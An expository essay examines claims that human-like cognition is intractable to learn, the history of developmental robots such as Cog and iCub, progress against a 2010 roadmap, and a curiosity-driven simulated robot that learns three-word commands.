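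Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij had earlier treated the restriction to distributions that can be sampled quickly as significant. The restriction serves a purpose, because human behaviour belongs to that class if human thinking is a tractable computation. But the class also contains the output of ciphers and endless kinds of gibberish that no person would produce. Guerzhoy's reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a response. A later article on psychology and AI, with van Rooij as corresponding author, still relies on the theorem to argue that machine learning cannot realistically reach human cognition.

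### What built-in structure changes

Every learner favours some patterns over others, a tendency called inductive bias. The right bias can make learning much easier. Suppose a lamp's state depends on 20 switches, which have 1,048,576 possible settings. A learner that assumed nothing about the rule could memorize the lamp's state for a thousand settings and would still have to guess it for the rest.

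Another learner assumes that a single switch controls the lamp, either directly or in reverse. That leaves only 40 possible rules, and a random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones. If the assumption is true, ten random examples leave only the correct rule at least 96% of the time. If it is false, the learner may never learn to predict the lamp correctly.

The theorem covers any learning method, so a fast learner will fail on some distribution whatever its bias. It can still succeed if its bias suits the distribution it actually meets. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters across a whole image. This suits natural images because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. A conference report by Neerlandistiek (2024) described the theorem more modestly than the original paper does, as holding "without additional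 assumptions on the class of models", and engineers spend much of their time looking for useful assumptions of this kind.

If human behaviour is the only target, learning it cannot be intractable in the theorem's sense. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates this behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored its examples and printed that program would solve the problem immediately, provided that the program fits within the size limit. Nobody knows how to write this method, but a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists, known or unknown. A repaired proof would therefore have to cover a family of targets, such as every language and culture in which a child could grow up. It would also need a mathematical description of that family, which nobody has.

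A proof might instead start from the idea that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are very hard to learn from. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because human working memory is small. They use pen and paper for long calculations, and a learner that sees the written steps may have a much easier problem than one that sees only the question and the answer. Leaving out steps can also make a task impossible in an uninteresting way. For example, without the key, no person or machine can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key that is used only once.

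### Hard in the worst case

A family of problems can be NP-hard even if some of its members are easy. Guerzhoy uses SAT as a comparison, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard, but it can be solved quickly when no condition involves more than two variables. Showing that a particular SAT problem is hard therefore requires examining that problem.

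In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard, in general, to decide whether a network of just three units can fit a set of examples perfectly. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights. This is consistent with the proof because they accept imperfect fits, use networks larger than necessary and work with data that have helpful structure.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people, since online banking depends on problems that are hard in practice. But the ciphers that protect it have to be hard to break for nearly every key, and a proof of worst-case hardness does not guarantee that. To show that human-like learning is hard in practice, someone would need evidence that typical human situations resemble ciphers more than photographs.

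### Learners that explore and have teachers

Ingenia may use any method, but the only information it receives is examples drawn from D. A developmental robot can push a cup to see whether it falls, and a teacher can choose an easier task or show the robot the next step. The theorem does not cover this kind of learning.

Feedback on each step can greatly reduce the number of tries a learner needs. For example, a lock might have 20 two-position switches and open at only one setting. Someone who learns only whether it opened may need more than a million tries. If a teacher says after each change whether that switch is now right, 20 tries are enough.

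Theorems also show how asking questions can help a learner. In 1987 Dana Angluin proved that a learner can efficiently learn any finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of internal states) if it can test inputs it chooses and receives a counterexample whenever its theory is wrong. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that learning these machines from random examples alone would be as hard as breaking well-known ciphers.

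Exploration and teaching do not make everything learnable, though. Modern ciphers, for example, are designed to withstand attackers who choose their own test messages. So someone could probably prove a version of the theorem for a robot that has to master any possible world. That version would have the same gap as the original, because a robot only has to learn in this world.

### Are children a counterexample?

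Children acquire human cognition in about twenty years, from far less experience than an exponential search would need. Their example refutes the broader idea that nothing can acquire human-like cognition from limited experience, but not the theorem itself, since no child can learn every distribution.

Van Rooij's own principles support the same conclusion. She has defended the tractable cognition thesis since 2008. As *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes it, the thesis holds that a model of a human ability is inadequate if it requires intractable computation. Van Rooij and Wright recommend revising a formal description of an ability if it turns out to be intractable. That advice would apply to Ingenia's problem if the problem were a description of what children do.

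A defender of the theorem can point to the head start that evolution gives children, but evolution was also a physical process with limited resources. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if producing language-using organisms is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or P = NP, contrary to the usual assumption that some problems in NP have no fast exact solution. He finds the second easier to believe.

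His earlier reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests the less dramatic explanation that evolution only had to produce animals that could learn in one world, not in the worst case. In that world, objects persist, causes are mostly local and parents help.

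## The first robots built to develop like infants

Even a machine that has to learn in only one world needs something to start with. Alan Turing considered what a machine should start with more than forty years before engineers built a humanoid robot to find out.

### Turing's child machine

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing compared a baby's cortex to an "unorganised machine", a network of simple units connected more or less at random, and suggested that training could organize it. He also considered giving a machine cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands and letting it roam the countryside. He thought this was probably a sure way to produce a thinking machine, but far too slow and impractical. He preferred to start with a brain that had almost no body and teach it games, languages and mathematics.

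Turing's better-known argument, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), was partly about labour. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write an adult-level program by hand, but he thought a program for a child's mind might be much shorter. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He did not expect the first child program to succeed, but he hoped that experimenters trying one after another would be quicker than evolution because they could work out why a version had failed.

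Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook is the weakest part of his argument. In *Integration of Action and Language Knowledge*, Cangelosi, Metta and colleagues (2010) cite evidence that newborns already have some basic knowledge of objects, quantities and other people, and that structure in their motor and sensory systems begins to form in the womb. The more of this that has to be built into a machine, the less work Turing's plan saves. It could still save a lot, because even a long program for a baby might be far shorter than one for an adult.

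### Weng's case for not knowing the task

By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but computers were still bad at recognizing ordinary objects in a film. Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, explained the difference with the idea of muddiness. *From Neural Networks to the Brain*, by Weng and Hwang, rates a task's muddiness by its surroundings, its input, the internal representation it needs, its output and its goal. Chess with typed moves is clean in all five, while navigating a city by sight is muddy in nearly all, because the surroundings change, objects hide one another and nobody can list in advance what the machine will meet.

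Weng and Hwang propose multiplying the ratings to measure how much intelligence a task requires. They accept that the factors overlap, and there is no agreed scale for factors like background complexity, so the product is more useful as a way of thinking about tasks than as a measurement.

Their main point is about the programmer. If A(0) is the machine when its builders finish it, H is what the builders do, E is the rough kind of surroundings and T is the task, then:

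ordinary engineering: A(0) = H(E, T)

developmental engineering: A(0) = H(E)

In ordinary engineering, someone who knows that the robot will have to navigate puts the concept of a location into the program. In the developmental version T is missing, so the programmer cannot do this, and the robot has to form whatever concepts it needs. Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2000), in *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*, turned this into requirements:

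- The program may suit a particular body but not a particular task.
- The programmer does not know which tasks the robot will learn.
- The program creates its own internal representations from raw sensor signals.
- It learns in real time while it acts, and can learn from a single instance.
- It can keep adding new tasks.

Weng and Hwang add that after the robot's "birth", people may teach it through its senses and movements but may not inspect or edit the representations in its brain, just as a mother teaches a child without seeing into the child's brain. The program may start with anything that is innate in people, such as the reflex that turns a baby's head towards a touch on the cheek.

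Some of the support came from experiments at MIT, where researchers had rerouted the optic nerves of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets learned to use that part for visual tasks. This suggests that cortex has fairly general ways of learning, though it does not show that they are simple enough to program.

Weng's robot SAIL learned to aim its eyes at objects, begin reaching for them, move its arm on spoken command and steer by sight. Another early robot, Darwin V in San Diego, learned to recognize visual patterns in different positions and associate them with pleasant or unpleasant stimuli. These tests used physical robots, but each skill linked a sight or a sound to a fairly simple response. Weng and colleagues, who were asking American agencies to fund the field, predicted much more. They wrote that a new synthesis of neuroscience, psychology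 and computing was "on the horizon" and that software from robots of different mental ages could run on "millions of other computers".

Weng's argument is good against programs written by hand for each task, but weaker as a case for robots that learn like infants. A large language model also forms its own representations, and its trainers do not know every task that its users will bring. Yet it has no body and learns from data that people prepared in advance. Weng and colleagues held that a network trained only on such data does not develop a mind.

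### Cog

In 1993 Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein of MIT announced a plan to build the kind of embodied machine that Turing had thought impractical. Their paper *Building Brains for Bodies* said that the robot, Cog, would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience to accomplish increasingly abstract tasks. Cog had a head, a torso and two arms but no legs, with 21 joints that moved independently. Each eye had a wide-angle camera and a narrow-angle one, roughly like a human eye, which sees detail only at the centre of its view.

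The clearest example of learning on Cog was pointing, which Matthew Marjanović, Brian Scassellati and Matthew Williamson described in 1996. Cog first learned to move its eyes to a target. After each eye movement, it measured how far the target was from the centre of the image and adjusted its map from image positions to eye movements. After about 2,000 trials, its eyes landed close to the target. It then learned to point by looking at a target, swinging its arm, finding the moving arm in the image and using the distance between arm and target to correct its next attempt. Nobody had to label the right answers because the robot could measure its own errors.

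Giorgio Metta and Paul Fitzpatrick later had Cog poke objects. Whatever moved together after a poke was probably one object, so poking helped Cog distinguish a toy from the table under it. Cog also learned which way a toy car and a bottle tend to roll. When Cog had to poke an object in the direction it tends to roll, it made 15 mistakes in 100 trials.

These results help answer the question of how much experience learning takes, since a baby can easily make a few thousand movements. But the skills were close to those of a baby's first year, and they mostly came from separate research projects, each with its own design. Some of the most impressive skills, such as turning a crank or sawing, relied on rhythm-generating circuits that engineers had designed. Cog never held a conversation or moved on to abstract tasks. MIT had stopped developing it by 2003, and it is now in a museum.

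### iCub

The European project RobotCub began in 2004 to study how cognition develops and to give other laboratories a robot to study it with. The robot, iCub, is about a metre tall, roughly the size of a three-year-old, and has 53 motorized joints, many of them in its hands. Its designs and software are open, and dozens of laboratories have used it, which makes it much easier for them to repeat each other's experiments.

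iCub's skills came from many learning methods. In 2010 Petar Kormushev and colleagues taught it archery with a toy bow, and it learned to hit the centre of the target in eight attempts. It could learn so quickly because the engineers had shown it how to hold the bow and release the arrow, and had given it a learning procedure that used the distance and direction of each miss. By Weng's standard this hardly counts as development, because the programmers knew the task perfectly well.

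### How iCub learned a model of its arm

A baby waves its arms long before it can reach for a toy. Roboticists call the equivalent motor babbling, which means making varied movements without a target in order to learn what they do. Vishwanathan Mohan and colleagues used it in their work on reaching with iCub, which they first published in 2009. Broz, Nehaniv and colleagues (2014), in *The ITALK Project*, describe the resulting movements as an interaction between the robot's goal and a body model that it has acquired. The method works roughly as follows:

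1. The robot moves its joints to many different angles and records where its hand ends up each time.
2. A neural network learns to predict the position of the hand from the joint angles. This is the body model.
3. The robot uses the network to work out how far the hand would move if each joint turned slightly.
4. To reach for something, the robot imagines that the target is pulling on its hand like a spring.
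5. Each joint gives way in proportion to how much it would help. The robot updates the imagined hand position and repeats the process until the hand arrives.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

F = k × (target position − hand position)

change in joint angles = a × Jᵀ × F

F is the pull, k sets its strength, and a sets how readily the joints give way. J is the table of sensitivities from step 3, and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, which converts a pull on the hand into a turn of each joint.

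In this invented example, an arm has a shoulder and an elbow and moves its hand only from side to side. During babbling, turning the shoulder 4 degrees and the elbow 10 moves the hand 5 centimetres, and turning the shoulder 10 degrees and the elbow 5 moves it 6.5. The only sensitivities that fit both observations are 0.5 centimetres per degree for the shoulder and 0.3 for the elbow.

Now a toy appears 10 centimetres away. With k and a set to 1, the shoulder turns 0.5 × 10 = 5 degrees and the elbow 0.3 × 10 = 3 degrees. The hand moves 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 3.4 centimetres, leaving 6.6. Each repetition removes 34% of the remaining distance, so after ten steps the hand is less than 2 millimetres away. A real arm's sensitivities change with its posture, so the robot needs many more babbling movements and a network instead of two numbers.

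An arm with seven joints can put its hand in the same place in many ways, and the average of two good postures may be a bad one. A robot that learned a single "right" posture for every target could end up with such averages. The imagined spring also avoids this problem, because the robot only has to predict where its hand will be from the positions of its joints, which is easier. If the toy is out of reach, the arm stretches towards it and stops short, much as a child's would.

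Here iCub learned the geometry of its own body. Engineers supplied the joint sensors, the spring and the rule for giving way. These are a reasonable starting point for reaching, but they don't give a robot a reason to reach for the toy, which work on curiosity tries to provide.

### From reaching to speaking

ITALK, a European project that used iCub as its main robot, tried to connect actions, social learning and language, up to the level of a two-year-old. In one series of experiments, iCub babbled random syllables to a person. When it happened to produce a word, the person's positive feedback made it more likely to repeat that word. In others, people taught it the names of things it could see or feel, and an extended version learned to combine adjectives with nouns.

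In simulated experiments by Elio Tuci and colleagues, robots learned to indicate, touch or move a red, green or blue object on command. Some of the successful robots could also carry out combinations of action and color that were missing from their training. This is compositional generalization, but with only nine possible commands.

For the project's final demonstration, the researchers joined four of their systems on iCub. The robot first learned the names of objects from a tutor, then words for actions and properties, and finally some simple grammar and ways to build complex actions from simple ones. Broz and colleagues' overview gives no success rates, so the demonstration is better evidence that one robot can combine these abilities than that it can do so reliably. It is also weak evidence that a robot can learn without engineers, because the researchers had built and connected the systems.

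### What became of the 2010 roadmap

Cangelosi and colleagues, many of whom built iCub or worked on ITALK, also published a plan for the following twenty years. They set milestones for action, language, social learning and the integration of all three. They said researchers could use the milestones to judge progress, although these were not a rigid sequence and the distant ones were hard to foresee.

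The milestones have no pass marks, so the verdicts below are judgements. "Met" means that at least one system did roughly what the milestone describes, even if only in a very limited laboratory setting. "Partly met" includes cases where a system gained the ability without learning it through a body and a teacher. The dates count from 2010.

| Due | Milestone | Outcome | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
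| 2012 | Action: find, look at, reach for and clasp an object | Met | iCub and similar robots, with parts of the skill built in |
| 2012 | Language: learn simple sentences from demonstrations and recombine their parts | Met | Simulated robots with a few words |
| 2012 | Social: learn from gaze and turn-taking, and learn whole phrases from speech timed to actions | Partly met | iCub |
| 2012 | Integration: represent actions and their names together | Met | Small neural networks in robots and simulations |
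| 2014 | Action: build complex actions from simple ones | Partly met | iCub, in short sequences |
| 2014 | Language: learn the five basic English sentence types from demonstrations | Partly met | Small neural networks connected to iCub |
| 2014 | Social: recognize teaching, follow what a teacher means and learn several uses of "no" | Partly met | iCub |
| 2014 | Integration: reproduce the effects of action on human language understanding, and evolve both skills together | Partly met | Neural models and simulated robots |
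| 2016–18 | Action: connect sentence patterns with composite actions through social learning | Partly met | iCub, with few actions |
| 2016–18 | Language: learn through language games with shared attention | Met | Robots in games with fixed rules |
| 2016–18 | Social: use turn-taking and speech melody to learn grammar, and learn by watching a rival pupil | Partly met | Robots that take turns, without the grammar |
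| 2016–18 | Integration: put brain models of action and language into robots | Partly met | Small brain-inspired networks |
| 2020 | Action: learn general rules for actions from people, and link them to language | Partly met | Neural networks trained on many robot demonstrations |
| 2020 | Language: learn from increasingly varied speech and a less scripted tutor | Partly met | Language models trained on transcripts of speech to children, without a tutor |
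| 2020 | Social: combine speech melody, motivation and context when learning language | Unmet | Voice assistants converse but do not learn language this way |
| 2020 | Integration: use grammar to create new complex concepts of movement and perception | Partly met | Language models that combine existing robot skills |
| 2025 | Action: generalize over goals, and match nested actions to nested sentences | Partly met | Vision-language-action models and language-model planners |
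| 2025 | Language: communicate cooperatively by inferring goals and beliefs | Partly met | Large language models |
| 2025 | Social: understand people's motives over time, and build up a personal history | Partly met | iCub with a record of its past interactions, in set situations |
| 2025 | Integration: build a large vocabulary of abstract concepts on bodily experience | Unmet | Language models have the vocabulary without the bodily experience |
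| 2030 or later | Action: learn a rich repertoire from descriptions and social contact | Partly met | Vision-language-action models |
| 2030 or later | Language: learn complex grammar from natural amounts of input | Partly met | Language models trained on about as many words as a child hears |
| 2030 or later | Social: learn socially in open-ended situations | Unmet | None known |
| 2030 or later | Integration: acquire open repertoires of actions and words that combine freely | Unmet | Current robot policies still fail on many new combinations |

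Of the twenty milestones already due, four are met, fourteen partly met and two unmet. A stricter judge could easily rate some of the early ones lower, since a milestone may count as met on the basis of nine commands in a simulation. Up to 2018 nearly all the progress came from developmental robots and small models, but from 2020 onwards it came mostly from networks trained on huge collections of text or robot demonstrations.

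A central claim of the roadmap by Cangelosi and colleagues is that a system needs the whole range of bodily and social skills to develop proper language. Language models count against this claim, because they now write and converse fluently with almost none of those skills. A defender can reply that fluent text is not proper language, because a model that has never lifted anything does not fully understand "heavy". That may be true, but it makes the claim much harder to test unless someone names a task that such a model would fail.

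The roadmap also assumed that children need little inborn grammar and work out much of their language from patterns in what they hear. This assumption has held up better. Language models learn a great deal of grammar from such patterns without built-in grammatical rules, although most are trained on far more words than any child hears.

### Why progress was slow

In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2024), a position paper first posted in 2023, Mark Stefik and Robert Price of the research institute SRI International conclude that the abilities of developmental systems do not surpass those of children younger than toddlers. They identify three abilities that children acquire and robots have not: communicating without words, talking and reading. Each lets a child learn from what other people know. A robot that cannot follow a pointing finger, ask a question or read a manual has to discover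 almost everything by itself.

Stefik and Price support the developmental approach, so their low estimate of its results is more credible than a rival's would be. There is no comparable support yet for their hypothesis that it may be a more direct route to human-compatible AI.

One explanation for the slow progress is that robots get too little experience. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has 8,760 waking hours in two years. A laboratory robot that ran for four hours on 250 days a year would need almost nine years to match that, and most experiments last weeks at most. People also tend to teach robots less well than they teach children. Broz and colleagues report that people adjust how they talk to a childlike robot to what they think it can do, rather than automatically talking to it as they would to a child. When a simple program moved the robot's gaze to whatever stood out,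 people did not start teaching it. A robot that learns little may therefore attract little teaching, which keeps it from learning more.

Hardware is a further obstacle. An iCub costs roughly €250,000, has delicate hands and needs engineers to maintain it. Stefik and Price point out that having several robots learn together would be expensive, and that someone would have to spend a great deal of time "parenting" them. Simulation is cheaper but cannot provide a real parent.

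How researchers divided the work may have mattered as much. One team typically built a model of gaze, another a model of word learning and a third a model of reaching, each with its own assumptions. A doctoral student with three years and one shared robot has good reasons to study a single component, but babies learn all of these skills together, and Stefik and Price think it is a mistake to treat them separately. They note that in experiments on play, robots played alone and so never needed to point something out to a playmate. Weng and Hwang had already warned that nobody could fully judge a component until it worked inside a complete system that keeps developing.

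Finally, the field had few shared tests. Image recognition had large public collections of labelled photographs, so researchers could compare methods. A developing robot is harder to score because it changes after the test, and its results depend on what it learned earlier and from whom. Stefik and Price propose borrowing methods from developmental psychology, such as showing the robot an impossible event and checking whether it conflicts with the robot's predictions.

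These explanations are plausible, but nobody has separated their effects. The learning methods themselves may also have been too weak, in which case more hours on a better robot would not have helped much. Cangelosi and colleagues listed scalable learning algorithms among the main challenges. Giving one robot years of varied experience with patient teachers would settle the question, but no laboratory is known to have done that.

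### Robots as explanations of children

Many developmental roboticists would say that this criticism judges the robots by the wrong goal. Broz and colleagues say ITALK's main aim was to produce insights, explanations and models of how action, social and language skills develop together. A model of how babies learn their first words can succeed even if the robot never learns a second language. Keeping the model small also lets researchers tell which factor produced the result.

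The best example is a 2015 study by Anthony Morse and colleagues. They gave iCub a word-learning task from infant research, in which a child sees an object in one place and later hears a name while looking at that place, now empty. The robot linked names to objects through its posture at the time, and it behaved as infants had in earlier experiments. The model also produced new predictions about how posture would affect which object a name was linked to. Morse and colleagues tested these predictions on infants and found support for them. The study therefore passed the test of prediction that Lungarella and colleagues had set for "baby robots".

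The defence is a good one for ITALK and for studies like Morse's, but not for SAIL or Cog. Weng and colleagues described SAIL as an engineering testbed meant to scale up to complex abilities, and Brooks and Stein wanted Cog to reach abstract thought. Successful predictions about infants' word learning also don't show that the same mechanism would take a robot beyond the abilities of a two-year-old.

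## A simulated robot that learns commands through curiosity

In most of the early experiments, engineers gave the robot a reason to move by choosing its target. Intrinsic motivation is an attempt to make this unnecessary by rewarding the robot for learning.

Psychologists used the term "intrinsic motivation" long before roboticists did, to describe people doing something because it interests them, but they disagreed about what makes something interesting. In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, the French roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) tried to turn the psychological theories into rules for a machine. They found the theories too vague to program and sometimes inconsistent.

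### Learning progress

The simplest rule is to reward surprise, measured as the error in the robot's predictions. But a robot following this rule might never leave a television showing static, because the next pattern of dots is unpredictable and the error stays high.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built a system that rewards learning progress instead:

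learning progress = average error a while ago − average error now

The robot calculates progress separately for each kind of situation. Suppose its error has stayed at 0.01 for a blank wall and at 0.9 for the static, but has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 for a rattle. Progress is 0 for the wall and the static and 0.2 for the rattle, so the robot goes back to the rattle. Once it can predict the rattle well, the error stops falling and the robot moves on to something else.

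In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues tried this on a real robot, a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat. It began with more or less random movements, then practised one kind of movement at a time, and later mostly bit the toy it could bite and hit the toy it could hit. Nobody had programmed that order. Oudeyer (2010) reports in *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences* that robots with the same kind of motivation also sorted their sensations by how well they could control them. Their own bodies ranked as the most controllable, followed by objects and then other robots.

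These experiments are good evidence that a robot can organize its own learning. But the engineers had supplied biting and hitting as ready-made movements, and the mat had few things on it to learn about. The experiments also left open whether curiosity helps a robot do what people ask of it.

### A crane that follows three-word commands

Tinker, Doya and Tani studied that question at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025). *Science Advances* published the study in July 2026.

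Their robot exists only in a physics simulator and looks like a truck crane. It has two wheels, an arm with two joints, 16 touch sensors and a 16 × 16 pixel camera that also registers distance. Each command combines one of six verbs (watch, be near, touch the top, push forward, push left, push right), one of six colours and one of five shapes, for example "push left magenta dumbbell". That makes 180 commands. The researchers trained each robot on 60 of them and held back the other 120 to test compositional generalization.

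Each trial starts with two objects in random places. One is the object in the command, and the other has a random colour and shape. The robot has up to 30 steps to carry out the command. To "watch" an object, for instance, the robot must face it from 6 to 10 metres away for six steps in a row. Success brings a reward and ends the trial.

Whenever the robot achieves a goal, even one that nobody asked for, it also receives feedback, a second signal that names what it has just done. For example, if it was supposed to watch a red cone but pushed a green pole to the left, the feedback is "push left green pole". Tinker and colleagues call the command and the feedback "voices", but both are codes for whole words, so the robot never has to pick words out of sound.

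### How the robot learns

The program has three main parts, all neural networks. The forward model, also called a world model, predicts what the robot will sense next. The actor chooses movements. The critic estimates how much reward a movement will eventually bring, and training shifts the actor towards movements with high estimates.

The forward model summarizes the situation in a set of hidden numbers, z. Just before each observation it has a guess about z, with some uncertainty, which is called the prior, p(z). The observation turns this into a revised guess, the posterior, q(z). A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D[q(z) ‖ p(z)], measures how big the revision was. For a single number whose two guesses have the same spread:

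D = (change in the guess)² ÷ (2 × spread²)

Suppose the spread is 1. The robot swings its arm through what seems to be empty space and hits a pole, and its guess moves from 0 to 2. Then D = 4 ÷ 2 = 2. If the robot had expected the pole, its guess might have moved by only 0.1, and D would be 0.005.

The forward model learns by reducing a quantity called free energy:

F = D[q(z) ‖ p(z)] − E[log p(next observation)]

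The first term, complexity, measures how much the model revises its guess. The second, accuracy, is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next, averaged over the revised guess (the E in the formula). A probability of 0.5 gives about −0.7, and 0.01 gives about −4.6. Lowering F therefore favours a model that predicts well and rarely has to change its guesses much. Lowering complexity alone would not be enough, because a model that never changed its guesses would have zero complexity but would predict badly.

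The actor learns by reducing a different quantity, the expected free energy:

G = −η × D[q(z) ‖ p(z)] − r − α × H

Here r is the reward for carrying out the command. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the actor's movements, and it keeps the actor from settling too early on one way of doing things. The weights η and α set how much curiosity and randomness count. All three terms have minus signs, so the actor lowers G by finding more reward, varying its movements more and causing bigger revisions.

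D appears in both equations with opposite signs, which keeps the robot exploring. The first time the robot bumps into a dumbbell, D is large and the actor gets a curiosity reward, so the robot bumps into it again. As the forward model trains on these bumps, it learns to predict them. D and the reward shrink, and the actor can get more reward by trying something else. The effect resembles that of learning progress, though the formula differs. It also offers some protection against the television, because static gives the robot almost no new information about its situation. In an earlier study with mazes, the same researchers found that this kind of curiosity coped with random noise better than a reward for prediction errors did.

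The equations come from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, living things act and perceive in ways that keep free energy low, which also limits how surprising their sensations can be. Active inference normally uses expected free energy to compare possible actions before choosing one. Tinker and colleagues use it as a training target instead, and the critic learns to estimate

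Q = r + η × D + α × H + γ × (Q at the next step)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is reinforcement learning, the ordinary trial-and-error method, with a task reward and two bonuses. If it works, that is evidence for the bonuses. It's much weaker evidence for the theory of the brain, since an engineer could add the same bonuses without believing any of it.

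### Curiosity made learning faster

After 60,000 trials, ten robots with full curiosity carried out the held-out commands 85.1% of the time on average. Robots without the curiosity reward did so 41% of the time. Robots that were curious about sight, touch and arm position, but not about the feedback, scored in between.

Curiosity roughly halved the practice the robots needed, but robots without it eventually did nearly as well. In what is probably the study's most informative experiment, Tinker and colleagues let robots without curiosity train for 120,000 trials, and these reached 80.8%.

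Halving the practice would still save an engineer 500 hours if a real robot took 30 seconds per trial. According to OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), the benefit was greatest for commands such as pushing, where the robot has to find the right object, drive to it and then move it in the right direction.

The forward model may have contributed more than curiosity did. Tinker and colleagues also trained a conventional system that had a memory but no forward model. Its success rate was almost 0% when it had to learn all six verbs, and about 59% on held-out commands when it had to learn only "watch", "be near" and "push forward". The robots that had a forward model but no curiosity learned all six. However, the conventional system was also smaller and differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forward model, and the researchers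 say they did not set out to show that their design beats others.

In another test, the robot saw only the first moment of a trial and then had to act on its own predictions instead of real observations. After full training, one robot touched the top of a yellow pillar this way. Halfway through training, the same robot had wandered off and predicted an object that did not exist. This example covers only one robot and one command, but it illustrates that the forward model contained usable knowledge of the simulated world by the end of training.

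### How much did the robots generalize?

The robots learned the trained commands first and the held-out ones later, which is consistent with memorizing first and finding the pattern afterwards. The changes in their hidden numbers also fit this explanation. Halfway through training, the arrangement of the verbs still varied from colour to colour, but by the end it was much the same for every colour, as though the network now handled verb and colour separately.

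The robot did much worse on untrained commands when its vocabulary was smaller. Four verbs, four colours and three shapes make only 48 commands. Tinker and colleagues again trained it on a third of them, and success on the rest fell to 29%. They suspect that the number of examples a learner needs grows with the total number of words (6 + 6 + 5) rather than the number of possible commands (6 × 6 × 5). If so, a learner that needed 60 examples for 17 words would need only about 1,060 for 300 words, even though 100 words of each type make a million commands.

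The experiment can't establish this, because the number of trained commands changed along with the size of the vocabulary. The large vocabulary came with 60 trained commands, an average of ten per verb, while the small one came with only 16, an average of four per verb. Sixteen commands are also easy to memorize, so a network can learn them without finding a pattern. Training on just 16 of the 180 commands would help to separate these explanations. Tinker and colleagues say that the idea needs much larger experiments.

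There are also two reasons to think that 85.1% overstates how much the robots could do with new combinations.

One is the feedback, which names whatever the robot has achieved. Tinker and colleagues describe no rule that keeps the 120 held-out commands out of it. A robot could push the red pillar left by accident and receive the words for it, even though nobody had given it that command. Full curiosity includes curiosity about the feedback, so the curious robots may have come across more of these descriptions. Any help would be indirect, since separate networks process commands and feedback. Children also overhear descriptions of what they do. But "untrained" here means only that nobody had given the robot the command or rewarded it for obeying, so the robot may already have met the combination.

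The other is that the robot may have used a shortcut, because with only two objects present it seldom needs all three words. The second object has a different colour about five times in six, so a robot that ignored shape would pick the right object about 92% of the time. If the researchers chose the 60 trained commands at random, about 81% of the held-out commands would share their verb and colour with a trained one. A robot that had only memorized pairs of verb and colour, without ever combining words in a new way, could then score nearly 75%.

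That figure is calculated from the design, and nobody has shown that the robots took the shortcut. Robots with the smallest vocabulary would have scored around 50% by using it, but they scored 29%, so those robots at least were not exploiting it fully. Still, the right comparison for 85.1% may be 75% rather than zero, which would make the result much less striking. A test with two objects of the same colour would show whether the robots had learned the shape words.

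### The dip in the learning curve

Young children who speak English often say "went", later switch to "goed", and eventually go back to "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning, because accuracy falls and then recovers. The usual explanation is that children first memorize the word, then discover the rule for past tenses and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions.

Tinker and colleagues created exceptions for the robots by swapping the meanings of two commands. A robot told to "watch magenta pillar" now earned a reward for going near the green pole, and one told to "be near green pole" earned it for watching the magenta pillar. After 60,000 trials, ten robots averaged 83% success on ordinary trained commands and 74% on held-out ones, but only 51% on the swapped ones. Individual robots' success on the swapped commands ranged from 5% to 90%, and few were close to the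 average.

Nine of the ten robots showed a U-shaped curve on the swapped commands. Without the swap, success on the same two goals rose steadily in all ten robots. The researchers scored each curve by how much better a dip fitted it than a steady trend did, and the difference between the groups was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0001). They counted dips as shallow as 3%, which is generous, but they scored the comparison group the same way.

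The hidden numbers of one robot suggest what happened. Early on, the commands were in no clear order. Halfway through, the swapped "watch" command was among the other "watch" commands, where the general rule would put it. By the end, it had moved to the "be near" commands.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that exceptions caused the dip. It is harder to tell whether the robots and children share a mechanism. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a simple network on English past tenses, and it also produced a U-shaped curve. Critics attributed the dip to the training schedule, which began with a few common verbs and then added hundreds of others all at once. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman later got dips from networks trained without such a sudden change. None of these networks had a body or a reward for curiosity.

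So a U-shaped curve is likely whether or not a machine learns as the crane does, which makes it very weak evidence that children learn that way. Perhaps any system that adjusts itself gradually and stores rules and exceptions in the same place will go through a dip. The paper also doesn't report a swapped-command experiment without curiosity, which would have shown whether curiosity contributed to the dip.

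Imitation alone does not prove that babies have an inborn sense of their own bodies and other people's. Oudeyer uses this example to show how similar behaviour can mislead. Many researchers took babies' very early imitation of gestures as proof of such a sense, but roboticists then built a robot that imitated without any representation of itself or of others. It learned to predict how its arm would look as it moved, and acted to remove any mismatch between the prediction and what it saw. When a second robot waved an arm in front of it, it copied the movement. This does not show how babies imitate.

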